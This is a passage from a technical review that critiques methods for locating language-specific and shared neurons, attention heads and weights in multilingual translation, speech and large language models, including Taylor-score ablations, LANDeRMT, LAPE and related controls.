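Ablating whole attention heads avoids this problem. Kim, Besacier and colleagues (2021), in *Do Multilingual Neural Machine Translation Models Contain Language Pair Specific Attention Heads?*, tested a model that translates French, German, Italian, Spanish and Korean into English. They masked heads one by one without retraining, each time choosing the head whose removal reduced BLEU the least. The most important heads were largely the same for all five languages, and about 30 per cent of heads could be removed with little loss of quality. In one of the few exceptions, masking a head lowered BLEU by up to 0.5 for the four European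 languages but raised it by 0.03 for Korean. These results support the finding that attention is mostly shared, although only for a model that always translates into English.

The claim about depth has weaker support. Tan, Wu and Monz (2024), in *Neuron Specialization*, counted how often feed-forward neurons were active in a model covering English and 30 other languages. For each language pair, they selected the most frequently active neurons in each layer until these accounted for 95 per cent of all activations, and measured how much the sets overlapped. The sets grew more distinct with depth in the decoder, as Xie and colleagues had found, but more alike in the encoder, contrary to the earlier result.

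The two studies examined different neurons. Tan and colleagues' sets contain most of each layer, including neurons active in every language, whereas Xie and colleagues measured sharing only in the least important tenth. The deeper encoder layers could therefore become more alike overall while their least important neurons become more specialised. The models, languages and scores also differed, so the disagreement may have another cause.

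### Do related languages use the same neurons?

Xie and colleagues plotted the Taylor scores of feed-forward neurons in the sixth encoder and decoder layers for translation from English into Spanish, Portuguese and Finnish. Spanish and Portuguese, which are closely related, had similar scores on most neurons. The scores for Finnish, which belongs to a different language family, had no obvious correlation with those for either language. Xie and colleagues give no correlation coefficients, and three languages are a small sample.

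Larger comparisons that used other measures gave similar results. Tan and colleagues found that target languages in the same family tended to activate the same decoder neurons, even when the languages used different scripts, as Arabic and Hebrew do. Maltese, a Semitic language, overlapped noticeably with the Romance languages, from which it has borrowed many words.

*Learning Language Specific Sub-network for Multilingual Machine Translation* (2021) found a similar pattern in weights instead of neurons. Its method, LaSS, fine-tunes a multilingual model separately on each language pair and keeps the largest weights as that pair's sub-network. Sub-networks were more alike when the languages were more closely related, both for translation into English and for translation out of it. The pattern did not appear in a further comparison, probably because both the source and target languages affected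 the sub-network in that case.

Related languages probably share more of a translation model than unrelated ones do. However, the same pattern appears in activation counts and weight sizes, so it does not support the Taylor score in particular.

### The erasure test

Xie and colleagues then tested whether the neurons had been labelled correctly. When they set a random 20 per cent of the general neurons in the finished model to zero, BLEU fell by about 15 to 20 points on every language pair. When they erased a random half of the neurons assigned to one pair, BLEU fell sharply for that pair but only a little for the others. They concluded that the general neurons hold knowledge common to all languages and that the remaining neurons hold knowledge specific to particular languages.

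The second result follows largely from how the model works. Suppose the rule has assigned neuron B only to language 1. The model sets B to zero whenever it translates into language 2 or 3, so erasing B cannot change those translations. The small losses on other pairs must have come from neurons like C, which several pairs share. The result would be much the same if the neurons had been assigned at random, as long as the model had trained with those assignments afterward.

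The sharp fall for the pair itself is also hard to attribute to the original model, because these neurons were in the lowest-scoring tenth of their layers before fine-tuning. Their low scores may have understated their joint effect, as happens with redundant neurons. But it is at least as likely that fine-tuning gave them a larger role, because each pair then shared them with fewer other pairs.

Erasing 20 per cent of the general neurons also removes more neurons than erasing half the language-specific ones, 18 per cent of each layer compared with at most 5 per cent. The larger loss of BLEU therefore doesn't show that a general neuron matters more than a language-specific one. Zeroing a random 18 per cent of all neurons would have provided a comparison.

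A better test would be to zero the selected neurons in the shared model before any fine-tuning and measure the loss on every language pair. If only the pairs assigned to those neurons got worse, the neurons would already have been specialised before fine-tuning. Xie and colleagues do not report this test.

### What would a random allocation have done?

The cause of the BLEU gains is also unclear, because Xie and colleagues report no model with randomly assigned neurons. They trained their allocated models further from the trained baseline, but do not describe training the baseline for the same extra time without allocation. They trained the adapter model from scratch. Some of the gain could therefore come from the extra training, and some from giving each language pair its own neurons, regardless of how they were chosen.

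The experiment with k partly addresses the first possibility. If all values of k had the same amount of extra training, training alone cannot explain why BLEU rose as k approached 0.7. But the experiment only shows that dividing up the weakest neurons helped, not that the division had to follow the scores.

*Data-Efficient Cross-Lingual Transfer with Language-Specific Subnetworks* (2022) found, in experiments outside translation, that random sub-networks did only about 5 per cent worse on the training languages than sub-networks chosen by importance. The paper suggests that a model can adapt to any fixed random sub-network during fine-tuning.

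Tan and colleagues ran the missing control for their own method, which is similar enough to be informative. They selected the most active neurons for each language pair and continued training with only those switched on, which left out about a quarter of each feed-forward layer. In the control, they kept a random 70 per cent instead. The table gives the average change in BLEU from their shared baseline, grouped by number of training sentences.

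| Method | 5 million sentences | 1 million | 100,000 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most active neurons | +1.6 | +1.3 | +1.2 | +1.3 |
| Random neurons | +0.2 | −0.2 | −0.9 | −0.2 |
| LaSS | +1.5 | +1.0 | −1.0 | +0.5 |

Overall, random selection removed the benefit, so the choice of neurons mattered. But for translation from English into the languages with the most data, choosing neurons at random still gained 0.9 points, half of the 1.8 gained by choosing the most active ones. Xie and colleagues' one-to-many gain was 0.32 points, small enough that a random allocation could match it.

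Even this control does not isolate language specificity. A random selection switches off many neurons that are important to every language, which would hurt translation even if no neuron were specific to one language. A stricter control would give each language another language's set of neurons, so the sets would be just as active in general but matched to the wrong language.

All the neurons that Xie and colleagues divided up had low average scores, so allocating them at random would probably have done less damage than in Tan and colleagues' experiment. Xie and colleagues' gain over random allocation could therefore be smaller than the 1.5-point difference between Tan and colleagues' two selections.

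### Are scores comparable between languages?

The threshold rule compares a neuron's score on one language pair directly with its score on another. This assumes that equal scores mean equal importance for both pairs, but scores tend to be higher for a language that the model predicts poorly. The following derivation, which Xie and colleagues did not make or test, estimates how large this effect could be.

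Let zⱼ be the network's raw output for word j, and pⱼ the probability it gives to that word. Let yⱼ be 1 for the correct word and 0 for all others. The derivative of the loss with respect to zⱼ is pⱼ − yⱼ, which is the prediction error for that word. By the chain rule, a neuron's gradient is

g = Σⱼ (pⱼ − yⱼ) · ∂zⱼ/∂h.

If the correct word has probability p, the absolute errors add up to 2(1 − p), which is 0.2 when p is 0.9 and 1.0 when p is 0.5. If the errors are spread over the wrong words in the same proportions, a neuron with the same activation and influence on the outputs in both cases would score about five times as high in the second.

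Suppose a neuron scores 0.30, 0.28 and 0.25 on three languages. The threshold is 0.7 × 0.30 = 0.21, so all three share the neuron. If the model predicts language 3 less well and all of that language's scores double, the neuron's third score becomes 0.50 and the threshold rises to 0.7 × 0.50 = 0.35. The neuron now counts as specific to language 3, even though its influence on the outputs hasn't changed.

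If a neuron matters equally to all pairs but one pair's scores are inflated by a factor of more than 1/0.7 ≈ 1.43, only that pair keeps the neuron. If this happened throughout the network, the pair with the highest loss would keep almost every neuron, while the others would lose most of the least important tenth. The pair with the largest scores also has the most influence on the average in step 3, and therefore on which neurons count as general.

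Some of Xie and colleagues' results fit this explanation. For most of the neurons they plotted from the many-to-many model, the highest score was twice the lowest. They use this to justify dividing up neurons, but a constant factor of two between pairs would produce the same pattern. They also saw many high peaks for Romanian to Italian and English to Romanian, and almost none for Italian to English. The baseline's BLEU was 23.79 and 24.64 on the first two and 37.55 on the third, so the peaks appeared where translation was worse. This is only suggestive, because BLEU is not strictly comparable between target languages and the paper doesn't report the loss for each pair.

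Normalising the scores for each pair, for example by dividing each score by the pair's average in that layer, would remove a constant factor. If the averages in the example were all 0.40 before the doubling, the neuron's normalised scores would be 0.75, 0.70 and 0.625, and all three languages would pass the new threshold of 0.525. Doubling every score for language 3 also doubles that language's average to 0.80, so the neuron's normalised score for it stays at 0.625 and the neuron stays shared.

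Cui, Sun and colleagues used ranks instead in *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026). They scored the weights of six language models in English, Chinese and French by multiplying each weight's size by its accumulated absolute gradients during fine-tuning. They converted the scores to percentiles within each language. A weight's specificity to French, for example, was its French percentile minus the higher of its English and Chinese percentiles. Rescaling all the French scores leaves these values unchanged.

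A drawback of ranks is that they discard the size of the differences between scores. A weight at the 60th percentile in French and the 10th in the other languages would get a specificity of 0.50, while one at the 99th percentile in French and the 60th in the others would get only 0.39, although French probably depends far more on the second weight. Cui and colleagues also normalised only the language-specific scores. To find weights important to all three languages, they added the raw scores, so a language with larger gradients would count for more.

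Any normalisation can also remove a real difference between languages. Exact ablation of a sample of neurons could help distinguish a real difference from an artefact. If zeroing the neurons damaged both languages equally but their scores were twice as high for one language, the difference in scores would be an artefact.

### Later work in translation

Later translation papers also divided up a shared model but mostly used other measures. In *Gradient Consistency-based Parameter Allocation for Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*, Huo, Feng and colleagues (2024) cite Xie and colleagues but compare their method with LaSS instead. They object that earlier methods judge importance within each language and ignore how the languages relate. That criticism fits LaSS better than the threshold rule, which compares a neuron's scores across language pairs.

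Their method measures how similar in direction the gradient for one language pair is to the gradients for the others, and gives fewer parameters to pairs whose gradients differ more. It reached 21.81 BLEU when translating from English into eight diverse languages, compared with 21.2 for LaSS and 20.67 for a shared model. He, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *Gradient-based Gradual Pruning for Language-Specific Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*, also used gradients to find a sub-network for each pair, and report gains on two translation datasets.

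Liu, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Continual Learning for Multilingual Neural Machine Translation via Dual Importance-based Model Division*, applied the idea to adding languages to a finished model. They looked for weights that were small in the original model but changed a lot during fine-tuning on the new language, without estimating the effect of ablating them. They removed these weights from the version that handles the old languages and retrained them for the new language. BLEU on the old language pairs fell only from 21.06 to 20.98, and the new pairs averaged 22.38. Ordinary fine-tuning gave 22.57 on the new pairs but reduced the old ones to 0.50.

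Simpler measures are also preferable because they take less computing time. Tan and colleagues report that finding the LaSS sub-networks for their 30 languages took 33 hours on four GPUs, because it requires separate fine-tuning for each pair, while counting activations took five minutes. A Taylor score also needs a backward pass, so it would take roughly three times as long as counting. That is still fast, but the small differences in Xie and colleagues' results give little reason to use even that much computing time when the goal is better translation.

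Tan and colleagues also warn that fine-tuning a model before looking for its sub-networks may create the specialisation that is later found, and note that different random seeds have led to different sub-networks. Xie and colleagues computed their scores on the shared model before fine-tuning it, so the problem with fine-tuning affects only their erasure test, not their choice of neurons.

Two studies of much larger models avoided the problem by removing parts without retraining. Both used mixture-of-experts models, which contain many alternative feed-forward blocks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. *Memory-efficient NLLB-200* (2022) removed up to 80 per cent of the experts from a model covering 202 languages with a negligible loss in translation quality. *Extracting Small Translation Specialists from LLMs by Aggressively Pruning Experts* (2026) pruned general-purpose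 language models down to the experts useful for translation. The pruned models also worked on languages that were not used in the pruning, which suggests that much of the translation ability is common to all languages. The paper adds that some language-specific parameters may be redundant, especially for languages with plenty of data. It also distinguishes parts that are sufficient for translation from those that are necessary, since a model can translate without an expert that it normally uses.

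## How has the score been used in multilingual large language models?

Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *LANDeRMT*, applied Xie and colleagues' idea, developed for dedicated translation models, to general-purpose language models. They fine-tuned BLOOM-7b1, a multilingual model with about 7 billion parameters, to translate in both directions between English and each of German, Italian, French, Arabic and Chinese. Fine-tuning on one language pair can harm a model's existing performance on another, and training on several pairs together can produce conflicting updates to the same parameters. To limit both problems, they used the Taylor score to choose which neurons to train on each pair.

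### How LANDeRMT selects neurons

The method has five steps:

1. Run translation prompts through the model and compute the average activation in each layer's feed-forward block. Select the four layers where this average differs most from the next layer's average.
2. For each neuron in those four layers, compute the Taylor score, |g·h|, on each language.
3. Compute the variance of each neuron's scores across languages. Label low-variance neurons general and the rest language-specific.
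4. Assign each specific neuron to the language on which it scores highest. A language pair uses the neurons of both its languages.
5. Fine-tune on all the pairs. For a sentence from one pair, use and update only the general neurons and that pair's specific neurons in the selected layers, and keep the rest of the model frozen. A routing formula sets the balance between the two groups.

The first step uses no gradients, and it may not find the layers that matter most for translation. Average activation followed a similar curve through the network for every language pair, especially in the early layers. Zhu and colleagues did not compare translation prompts with ordinary text, so the selected layers might show the same jump in activation on any input. Average BLEU was highest when they trained four of the 30 layers and fell when they trained more, but they did not report a run with four randomly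 chosen layers.

### Splitting neurons by variance

The variance is the average squared distance of a neuron's scores from their mean. Here is the rule applied to the four neurons from the earlier example, with half of them labelled general.

| Neuron | Scores for languages 1, 2 and 3 | Variance | Label by variance | Label under Xie and colleagues' rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90, 0.80, 0.85 | 0.0017 | general | general |
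| B | 0.60, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.056 | language 1 | language 1 |
| C | 0.30, 0.28, 0.05 | 0.013 | language 1 | languages 1 and 2 |
| D | 0.02, 0.01, 0.08 | 0.001 | general | language 3 |

Neuron D changes from specific to general. Its scores hardly vary because they are all close to zero, so the "general" category includes both neurons that matter for every language and neurons that matter for none. Neuron C is assigned only to language 1, although its score for language 2 is almost as high.

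Variance also grows with the size of the scores. A neuron with scores of 3.0, 2.6 and 2.8 matters about equally to all three languages, but its variance of 0.027 is twice that of neuron C. The rule could therefore assign it to language 1 and switch it off for every pair that doesn't include that language. Dividing the standard deviation by the mean score would correct this, but it would also make D look almost as specific as B (0.84 against 0.88), so a sensible rule would probably need a minimum score as well.

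Inflated scores for one language are a bigger problem here than under Xie and colleagues' rule, because the largest scores change the most. If the model predicts language 3 poorly and all scores for that language double, neuron A's scores become 0.90, 0.80 and 1.70. Its variance rises to 0.162, the highest of the four, and the rule assigns this general neuron to language 3. Zhu and colleagues do not describe normalisation between languages.

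### Did the Taylor score improve translation?

The experiments used 200,000 sentence pairs per translation direction for fine-tuning and compared LANDeRMT with several standard methods. LoRA trains small matrices whose product is added to the model's existing weights, and the combined method uses both adapters and LoRA. The table gives BLEU scores for four directions and the average over all ten.

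| Method | Trained parameters | English–German | English–French | English–Chinese | Chinese–English | Average of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | none | 11.71 | 19.58 | 6.14 | 22.02 | 15.61 |
| Full fine-tuning | 7B | 16.12 | 29.13 | 20.87 | 25.52 | 22.56 |
| Adapters | 806M | 15.61 | 28.08 | 15.18 | 25.05 | 20.91 |
| LoRA | 31M | 15.12 | 27.16 | 15.72 | 25.12 | 20.64 |
| Adapters with LoRA | 806M | 16.31 | 28.05 | 16.32 | 25.61 | 21.46 |
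| LANDeRMT | 805M | 18.85 | 31.91 | 22.47 | 28.11 | 24.81 |

LANDeRMT did best in all ten directions, beating full fine-tuning by 1.57 to 2.78 points while training about a ninth as many parameters. It also beat adapters with LoRA in ten directions on a second model, Baichuan2-7B.

Zhu and colleagues compared the method with three variants to find out which parts of it mattered. All three train only the four selected layers.

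| Trained in the four layers | English–French | French–English | English–Chinese | Chinese–English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All parameters | 27.63 | 27.12 | 22.81 | 24.28 |
| Specific neurons only | 22.27 | 21.46 | 16.18 | 23.16 |
| General neurons only | 28.15 | 27.83 | 23.52 | 25.08 |
| Both, with routing (LANDeRMT) | 31.91 | 30.55 | 22.47 | 28.11 |

In three translation directions, the full method beat general neurons alone by 2.7 to 3.8 points. From English into Chinese, it scored 1.05 points lower than general neurons alone, and slightly lower than training all the parameters in the four layers. The paper presents the ablation as evidence for routing, but the full method adds both the specific neurons and the routing to the general-only variant, so the results don't show how much each contributes.

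None of these comparisons tests the Taylor score itself. The paper doesn't report a direct test, which would keep the layers, routing and training the same but choose the neurons by mean activation, by weight size or at random. In Xie and colleagues' translation models, mean activation had worked about as well as the Taylor score. We can therefore credit the gains only to LANDeRMT as a whole.

The general-only variant beat training everything in the same layers by 0.5 to 0.8 points. This gain may not be evidence for the score, because the variant left out only about a tenth of the neurons, and leaving out a random tenth might have had the same effect.

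Zhu and colleagues also plotted the outputs of the two groups of neurons in layer 10. The languages overlapped for the general neurons and formed clearly separate clusters for the specific ones. The separation is partly a result of how they chose the neurons. The score includes the activation, so neurons whose scores differ between languages tend to have different activations too. They did not zero the specific neurons to see which languages got worse, so they did not test whether the labels describe what the original model depends on.

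### Problems in the published method

The appendix repeats the derivation of the Taylor score and drops the remainder on the grounds that the higher derivatives of the model's activation function "tend to zero". This is wrong for BLOOM, whose activation function, GELU, has a second derivative of about 0.8 at zero. In any case, the remainder depends only on the later layers. The estimate may still be accurate, as it was for most feed-forward neurons in Zhang and Wang's patching tests, but for a different reason.

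The score's accuracy would depend on where Zhu and colleagues measured the activation. Their cluster plots use the output of a layer that, in BLOOM's code, computes the weighted sums before GELU. If they also scored neurons at that point, the estimates were probably much worse, as in Zhang and Wang's tests.

The published rule for separating general from language-specific neurons contradicts the experiments. It sorts the variances from highest to lowest and sets the threshold at the variance in position ε × p, where p is the number of neurons in the layer and ε is 0.9. With 100 neurons, the threshold is the 90th-highest variance, so 90 neurons count as specific and 10 as general. But in the ablation study, 10 per cent of neurons were specific, and in a separate test BLEU was highest with 90 per cent general neurons. The researchers probably sorted the variances from lowest to highest.

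The routing formula seems to have a similar slip. It defines a weight

c = S / (S + G),

where S is the sum of the pair's specific neurons' Taylor scores and G is the sum for the general neurons. The general neurons then receive their usual input multiplied by c, and the specific neurons receive theirs multiplied by 1 − c. If the specific neurons hold a tenth of the total score, the general neurons get only a tenth of their normal input. Swapping S and G in the numerator would give them nine tenths, which was presumably the intention. The paper also describes the balance as something the model learns for each token, but the printed formula contains no trained parameter and nothing that depends on the token.

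### Scores on individual weights

A score of the same form, |g·w|, estimates the effect of zeroing a single weight w, where g is now the gradient with respect to that weight. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Linguistic Regions in Large Language Models*, used it to look for groups of weights in LLaMA-2 that serve one language or all of them. They trained the model further on up to 100,000 samples each of Arabic, Spanish, Russian, Chinese, Korean and Vietnamese, and added up each weight's scores during training.

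To find the weights for one language, they took the top 1 per cent for that language and removed those also in the top or bottom 1 per cent for any of the other five. Unlike the variance rule, this rule requires a high score, so a weight that resembles neuron D can't qualify. But the cut-off is sharp, so a weight just inside the top 1 per cent for Russian and just outside it for all the others would count as Russian.

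Zhang and colleagues then zeroed the Russian weights in LLaMA-2-7B without retraining and measured perplexity in 11 languages.

| Language | Original model | Russian weights zeroed | Lowest-scoring weights zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 12.06 | 41.38 | 12.14 |
| Ukrainian | 9.41 | 22.62 | 9.44 |
| Italian | 14.86 | 16.27 | 14.94 |
| Spanish | 17.08 | 17.89 | 17.21 |
| Chinese | 8.56 | 8.88 | 8.60 |
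| Arabic | 6.77 | 7.07 | 6.79 |

Perplexity more than tripled in Russian and more than doubled in Ukrainian, but rose by less than 10 per cent in each of the other nine languages. This is much better evidence of specificity than anything in *LANDeRMT*, because it comes from an intervention on a model that had not been trained to use the selected weights separately. The rise in Ukrainian also shows that the method finds weights shared by closely related languages. The six languages used for the subtraction did not include Ukrainian, so the subtraction did not remove the weights it shares with Russian.

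When Zhang and colleagues zeroed the Arabic weights, accuracy on an Arabic multiple-choice test fell from 25.6 to 1.5 per cent, whereas it was 26.7 per cent when they zeroed the Vietnamese weights instead. The drop is less dramatic than it looks, because they had excluded every question whose correct answer was option A, and the average probability that the model gave to A had risen from 0.36 to 0.64. A model that nearly always picks A would score close to zero on the remaining questions, however much Arabic it still understood. Still, the damage was concentrated in Arabic, since accuracy on an English test fell only from 42.5 to 39.3 per cent.

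They also looked for weights that all languages need, which they call the core linguistic region, by adding the scores for the six languages. Zeroing the top 3 per cent raised perplexity above 40,000 in all 11 languages, while zeroing a random 3 per cent raised it only slightly, for example from 12.06 to 13.73 in Russian.

The collapse isn't necessarily evidence of where the model stores knowledge shared between languages. In LLaMA-2-13B, resetting one normalisation parameter in an early layer raised perplexity from 5.9 to 83,224. Some parts of the network are evidently so fragile that disturbing them ruins every output. Removing one high-scoring dimension raised perplexity to 5,218, but only to 11.1 when Zhang and colleagues spared the two most sensitive dimensions. Removing ten still destroyed the model even with those two spared, so the effect wasn't due to them alone.

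Freezing the core weights during fine-tuning also reduced forgetting. After training on 100,000 Arabic sentences, perplexity in Chinese was 91 with the top 5 per cent of weights frozen and 563 without freezing, while perplexity in Arabic was almost the same in both cases. The difference in Chinese perplexity appeared at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ and was minimal at a tenth of that rate. LANDeRMT's stated learning rate is also 5 × 10⁻⁵. If Zhu and colleagues used it for full fine-tuning too, a lower rate might have narrowed the gap between the two methods.

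Cui and colleagues used the weight score to compare language models with the brain. They used the internal vectors of six language models to predict existing recordings of brain activity from 112 people listening to *The Little Prince* in their native English, Chinese or French. Zeroing 1 per cent of the weights that mattered to all three languages cut the correlation between predicted and recorded activity by 60 per cent. Zeroing the weights specific to one language mainly weakened the predictions for native speakers of that language.

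The second result is more informative. Zeroing the shared weights also raised the perplexity of one model, Qwen2.5-7B, from 6.75 to about 3.8 million. A model that damaged would probably predict brain activity poorly regardless of what the zeroed weights normally do.

### Scores on attention heads

Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Focusing on Language*, applied the score to whole attention heads. They placed a gate m, fixed at 1, on each head's output and estimated the effect of setting m to 0 as |m·∂L/∂m|, the gate version of g·h from *Skeletonization*. They kept this value for texts where ∂L/∂m was negative, meaning that the head lowered the loss, and used zero for the others. They then averaged the results over Wikipedia texts in each language.

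Because harmful cases are discarded, a head that consistently worsens the model's French can't rank as a French head, as it could with the ordinary absolute value. But a head with mixed effects can still outrank one that consistently helps. A head that lowers the loss by 0.4 on half the texts and raises it by 0.4 on the other half scores 0.2, although its average effect is zero, while a head that lowers the loss by 0.1 on every text scores 0.1. A signed average would rank the second head first.

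For each language, Liu and colleagues selected the top 2 per cent of heads, excluding those that ranked highly in every language, and switched off the selected heads together. The table gives some of the resulting perplexities.

| Model | Language | Original | Random heads off | Language's heads off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya-23-8B | English | 8.18 | 8.26 | 9.57 |
| Aya-23-8B | Chinese | 8.66 | 8.94 | 14.1 |
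| Llama-3.2-3B | English | 8.36 | 8.65 | 10.01 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Indonesian | 2.98 | 3.00 | 6.47 |
| Mistral-7B | English | 5.08 | 5.17 | 5.73 |
| Mistral-7B | Thai | 4.35 | 4.36 | 7.70 |

Switching off random heads is a weak comparison, because most heads contribute little. Switching off another language's heads is a harder test, and performance in almost every language still worsened most when its own heads were switched off. English had the smallest proportional rise in all three models, perhaps because many of the heads important for English ranked highly in every language and were therefore left out.

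Switching off English heads also made Mistral-7B less likely to summarise foreign-language articles in English instead of the article's own language. The share of summaries in the right language rose from 35 to 100 per cent for Vietnamese and from 67 to 100 per cent for Spanish. Liu and colleagues switched off 5 per cent of the heads for both languages but only 1 per cent for Hindi, Japanese and Thai, so the right number seems to depend on the language.

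In another experiment, they trained only the gates of the top 2 per cent of heads, 14 to 20 numbers per model, on 200 reading-comprehension questions. Average accuracy in Aya-23-8B rose from 55.3 to 61.1 per cent, compared with 56.2 per cent when they trained the same number of randomly chosen gates. This time they included heads that matter to every language, so the gain shows that the score finds useful heads but is little evidence of whether those heads are language-specific.

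Attention heads are few enough that researchers can measure the effect of ablating each one instead of estimating it. Aya-23-8B has 1,024 heads, so at ten passes a second, ablating each in turn would take less than two minutes per batch. This would be worth doing because the estimate can be much less accurate for the most important heads, as Zhang and Wang found.

Researchers have also used gradient-based scores to shrink multilingual models. *Probing Structured Pruning on Multilingual Pre-trained Models* (2022) describes a method that produces a separate, smaller network for each language. It scores attention heads and other components on that language's validation data, switches off those below a threshold, and then trains the model further.

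### Speech models

He, Yang and He (2021), in *Multilingual Byte2Speech Text-To-Speech Models Are Few-shot Spoken Language Learners*, used the Taylor score on a transformer that reads text aloud in more than 40 languages and dialects. They scored the feed-forward neurons on 1,000 examples per language, took each neuron's highest score at any position in each example, and averaged these scores over the examples. They then kept the top-scoring quarter of neurons in each layer as that language's sub-network.

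They also checked whether the scores were stable, which few papers in this literature do, by splitting a language's examples in half and scoring each half separately. In the sixth encoder layer, the two resulting sub-networks overlapped by 94 to 98 per cent. Sub-networks for different languages overlapped by only 14 to 23 per cent, so the differences between languages were not just noise from the choice of examples. Danish and Norwegian overlapped most, at 22.9 per cent, and Hindi and Urdu reached 20.3 per cent despite their different scripts. Bulgarian and Mandarin overlapped least, at 14.3 per cent.

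These percentages are hard to interpret because He and colleagues don't say how they calculated them, and two random quarters of a layer would also overlap. If the percentage is the share of one language's neurons that the other also uses, chance would give 25 per cent, and every pair of languages overlapped less than that. If it is the share of all the neurons in either set, chance would give 14.3 per cent, the same as the figure for Bulgarian and Mandarin. Either way, the most important neurons in this layer seem to be largely different for unrelated languages, whereas both Xie and colleagues and LANDeRMT label 90 per cent of neurons general. Taking the highest score in each example may contribute to this, since it favours neurons that respond strongly to a few sounds or letters.

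In *Language Adaptive Cross-lingual Speech Representation Learning with Sparse Sharing Sub-networks*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2022) compare the Taylor score with another way of choosing parameters, which *LANDeRMT* does not do. They started with a speech-recognition model trained on recordings in ten languages and removed 40 per cent of the weights for each language. One version removed the weights with the lowest squared score, (g·w)². The other first trained the model on one language for 50,000 steps and then removed the smallest weights. In both cases, they then trained the sub-networks together for another 50,000 steps. The table gives the average percentage of speech sounds that the model got wrong in nine languages.

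| Choice of weights | Error |
|---|---|
| Original model | 14.3 |
| No weights removed, 50,000 extra steps | 14.1 |
| Random weights removed for each language | 16.0 |
| Lowest Taylor scores removed for each language | 13.8 |
| Smallest weights removed for each language | 12.9 |
| Smallest weights removed, one selection for all languages | 14.5 |

The Taylor score did much better than random selection, but it beat extra training alone by only 0.3 points, compared with 1.2 points for weight size. In a larger model, the error was 12.2 originally, 12.0 with the Taylor score and 11.3 with weight size. Lu and colleagues attribute the difference to the Taylor version's simpler way of selecting weights.

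The comparison was uneven, though. The weight-size version trained the model on each language for 50,000 steps before the selection, which let the weights adapt to that language, while the Taylor version scored the original shared model. Computing the Taylor score after the same training would show whether the advantage came from weight size or from the extra steps.

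## How does it compare with other ways of finding language-specific neurons?

Most studies of language-specific neurons in large language models use methods other than the Taylor score. Some count how often a neuron fires in each language or compare its activations between languages. Others measure how much a neuron adds to its layer's output, or trace the model's output back to individual neurons. These methods measure different quantities, so two methods can select largely different neurons from the same model.

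### Firing rates

LAPE, the method of Tang and colleagues, starts from pₖ, the share of tokens in language k on which a neuron's activation is above zero. It rescales these shares so that they add up to 1 over all the languages, and then takes their entropy, which is low when one language dominates:

qₖ = pₖ / Σ p

LAPE = −Σ qₖ·log qₖ

With seven languages, the entropy is 0 for a neuron that fires in only one language and log 7 ≈ 1.95 for a neuron that fires equally often in all seven. A neuron that fires on 60 per cent of French tokens and 2 per cent of tokens in each other language has an entropy of 0.75.

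Rescaling discards the overall rate, so a neuron with rates of 6 and 0.2 per cent would also score 0.75. When Tang and colleagues select the 1 per cent of neurons with the lowest entropy, they therefore also require a firing rate above a threshold in at least one language. The threshold is the 95th percentile of all firing rates, which was 0.515 in LLaMA-2-70B.

*How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025), which applied LAPE to programming languages, warns that the method is highly sensitive to these cut-offs. *Language Arithmetics* reports that raising the cut-off from 1 to 5 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B increased the number of Maltese neurons from 617 to 5,043, but the number of English neurons only from 61 to 151.

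The choice of languages also matters, as *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer* (Mondal, Sen and colleagues, 2025) points out. If the set contains only Spanish and Chinese, a neuron that fires on Spanish but not Chinese has an entropy of 0. Adding Portuguese, on which the neuron fires just as often as on Spanish, raises its entropy to 0.69, although the neuron hasn't changed.

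Mondal and colleagues propose scoring neurons separately for each language, by how often a neuron's activation exceeds a 90th percentile. As written, their formula uses the neuron's own 90th percentile in that language. Every neuron would then exceed its cut-off on 10 per cent of tokens and all neurons would tie, so they presumably used a cut-off shared by many neurons. Even with a shared cut-off, the method finds neurons that are strongly active in a language without checking whether they are equally active in others.

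Kojima, Okimura and colleagues (2024), in *On the Multilingual Ability of Decoder-based Pre-trained Language Models*, also used activations to look for neurons that fire uniquely for one language. The sets of neurons for the six languages overlapped by less than 5 per cent.

### Whole distributions of activations

Counting how often an activation is above zero suits ReLU, but Llama models use SiLU, whose output can fall to about −0.28. A neuron can also fire on every token in every language and still be much more active in one of them. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* therefore compares the full distributions of a neuron's activations. For languages k and m, the overlap is

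S = ∫ min(pₖ(v), pₘ(v)) dv,

where pₖ(v) is the density of activation value v on text in language k. The overlap is 1 if the distributions are identical and 0 if they share no values.

For each neuron, the method splits the languages into two groups so that the largest overlap between a language in one group and a language in the other is as small as possible. If that overlap is low enough, the method assigns the neuron to the smaller group, which can be one language or several, such as Chinese and Japanese. In Llama-3.1-8B, selecting the 1 per cent of neurons with the lowest overlap set the limit at 0.40.

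Results from the overlap method may explain why LAPE finds so few English neurons. In LLaMA-2-70B, Tang and colleagues assigned 836 neurons to English and about 5,000 to 6,000 to each of six other languages. They speculate that English needs fewer neurons of its own because it dominates the training data. In Llama-3.1-8B, the overlap method found 188 English neurons, compared with LAPE's 61, and 70 per cent of the 188 had a negative average activation on English text. Many neurons may distinguish English by being inactive, and a search for high firing rates would miss them.

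### The change in a layer's output

*How do Large Language Models Handle Multilingualism?* (2024) introduces Parallel Language-specific Neuron Detection, or PLND, which measures the effect of deactivating a neuron. However, it measures the effect on the vector that leaves the neuron's own layer, and not the effect on the loss. If T(x) is the layer's output for input x, and T′(x) is its output with the neuron switched off, the neuron's importance is

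‖T′(x) − T(x)‖,

the length of the difference between the two vectors. A neuron counts as specific to a language if it is consistently important in documents in that language. The method covers attention as well as feed-forward blocks.

For a feed-forward neuron, this has a simple relation to the Taylor score. Switching the neuron off removes its term n × w from the residual stream, so at one token its PLND importance is |n|·‖w‖. Let u be the gradient of the loss with respect to the residual stream just after the layer. By the chain rule,

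|g·h| = |n|·‖w‖·‖u‖·|cos θ|,

where θ is the angle between w and u. The Taylor score is thus the PLND importance multiplied by how strongly the loss responds to the residual stream and how closely the neuron's output vector lines up with that response. A neuron that adds a long vector at right angles to u has a high PLND importance and a Taylor score of zero.

### Relevance to the output

Le and Li base CRANE on layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the model's output among its neurons. The calculation starts with an amount of relevance at the output and passes it back layer by layer, keeping the total constant. In the basic rule for a linear layer with outputs zⱼ = Σ aᵢ·wᵢⱼ, input i receives

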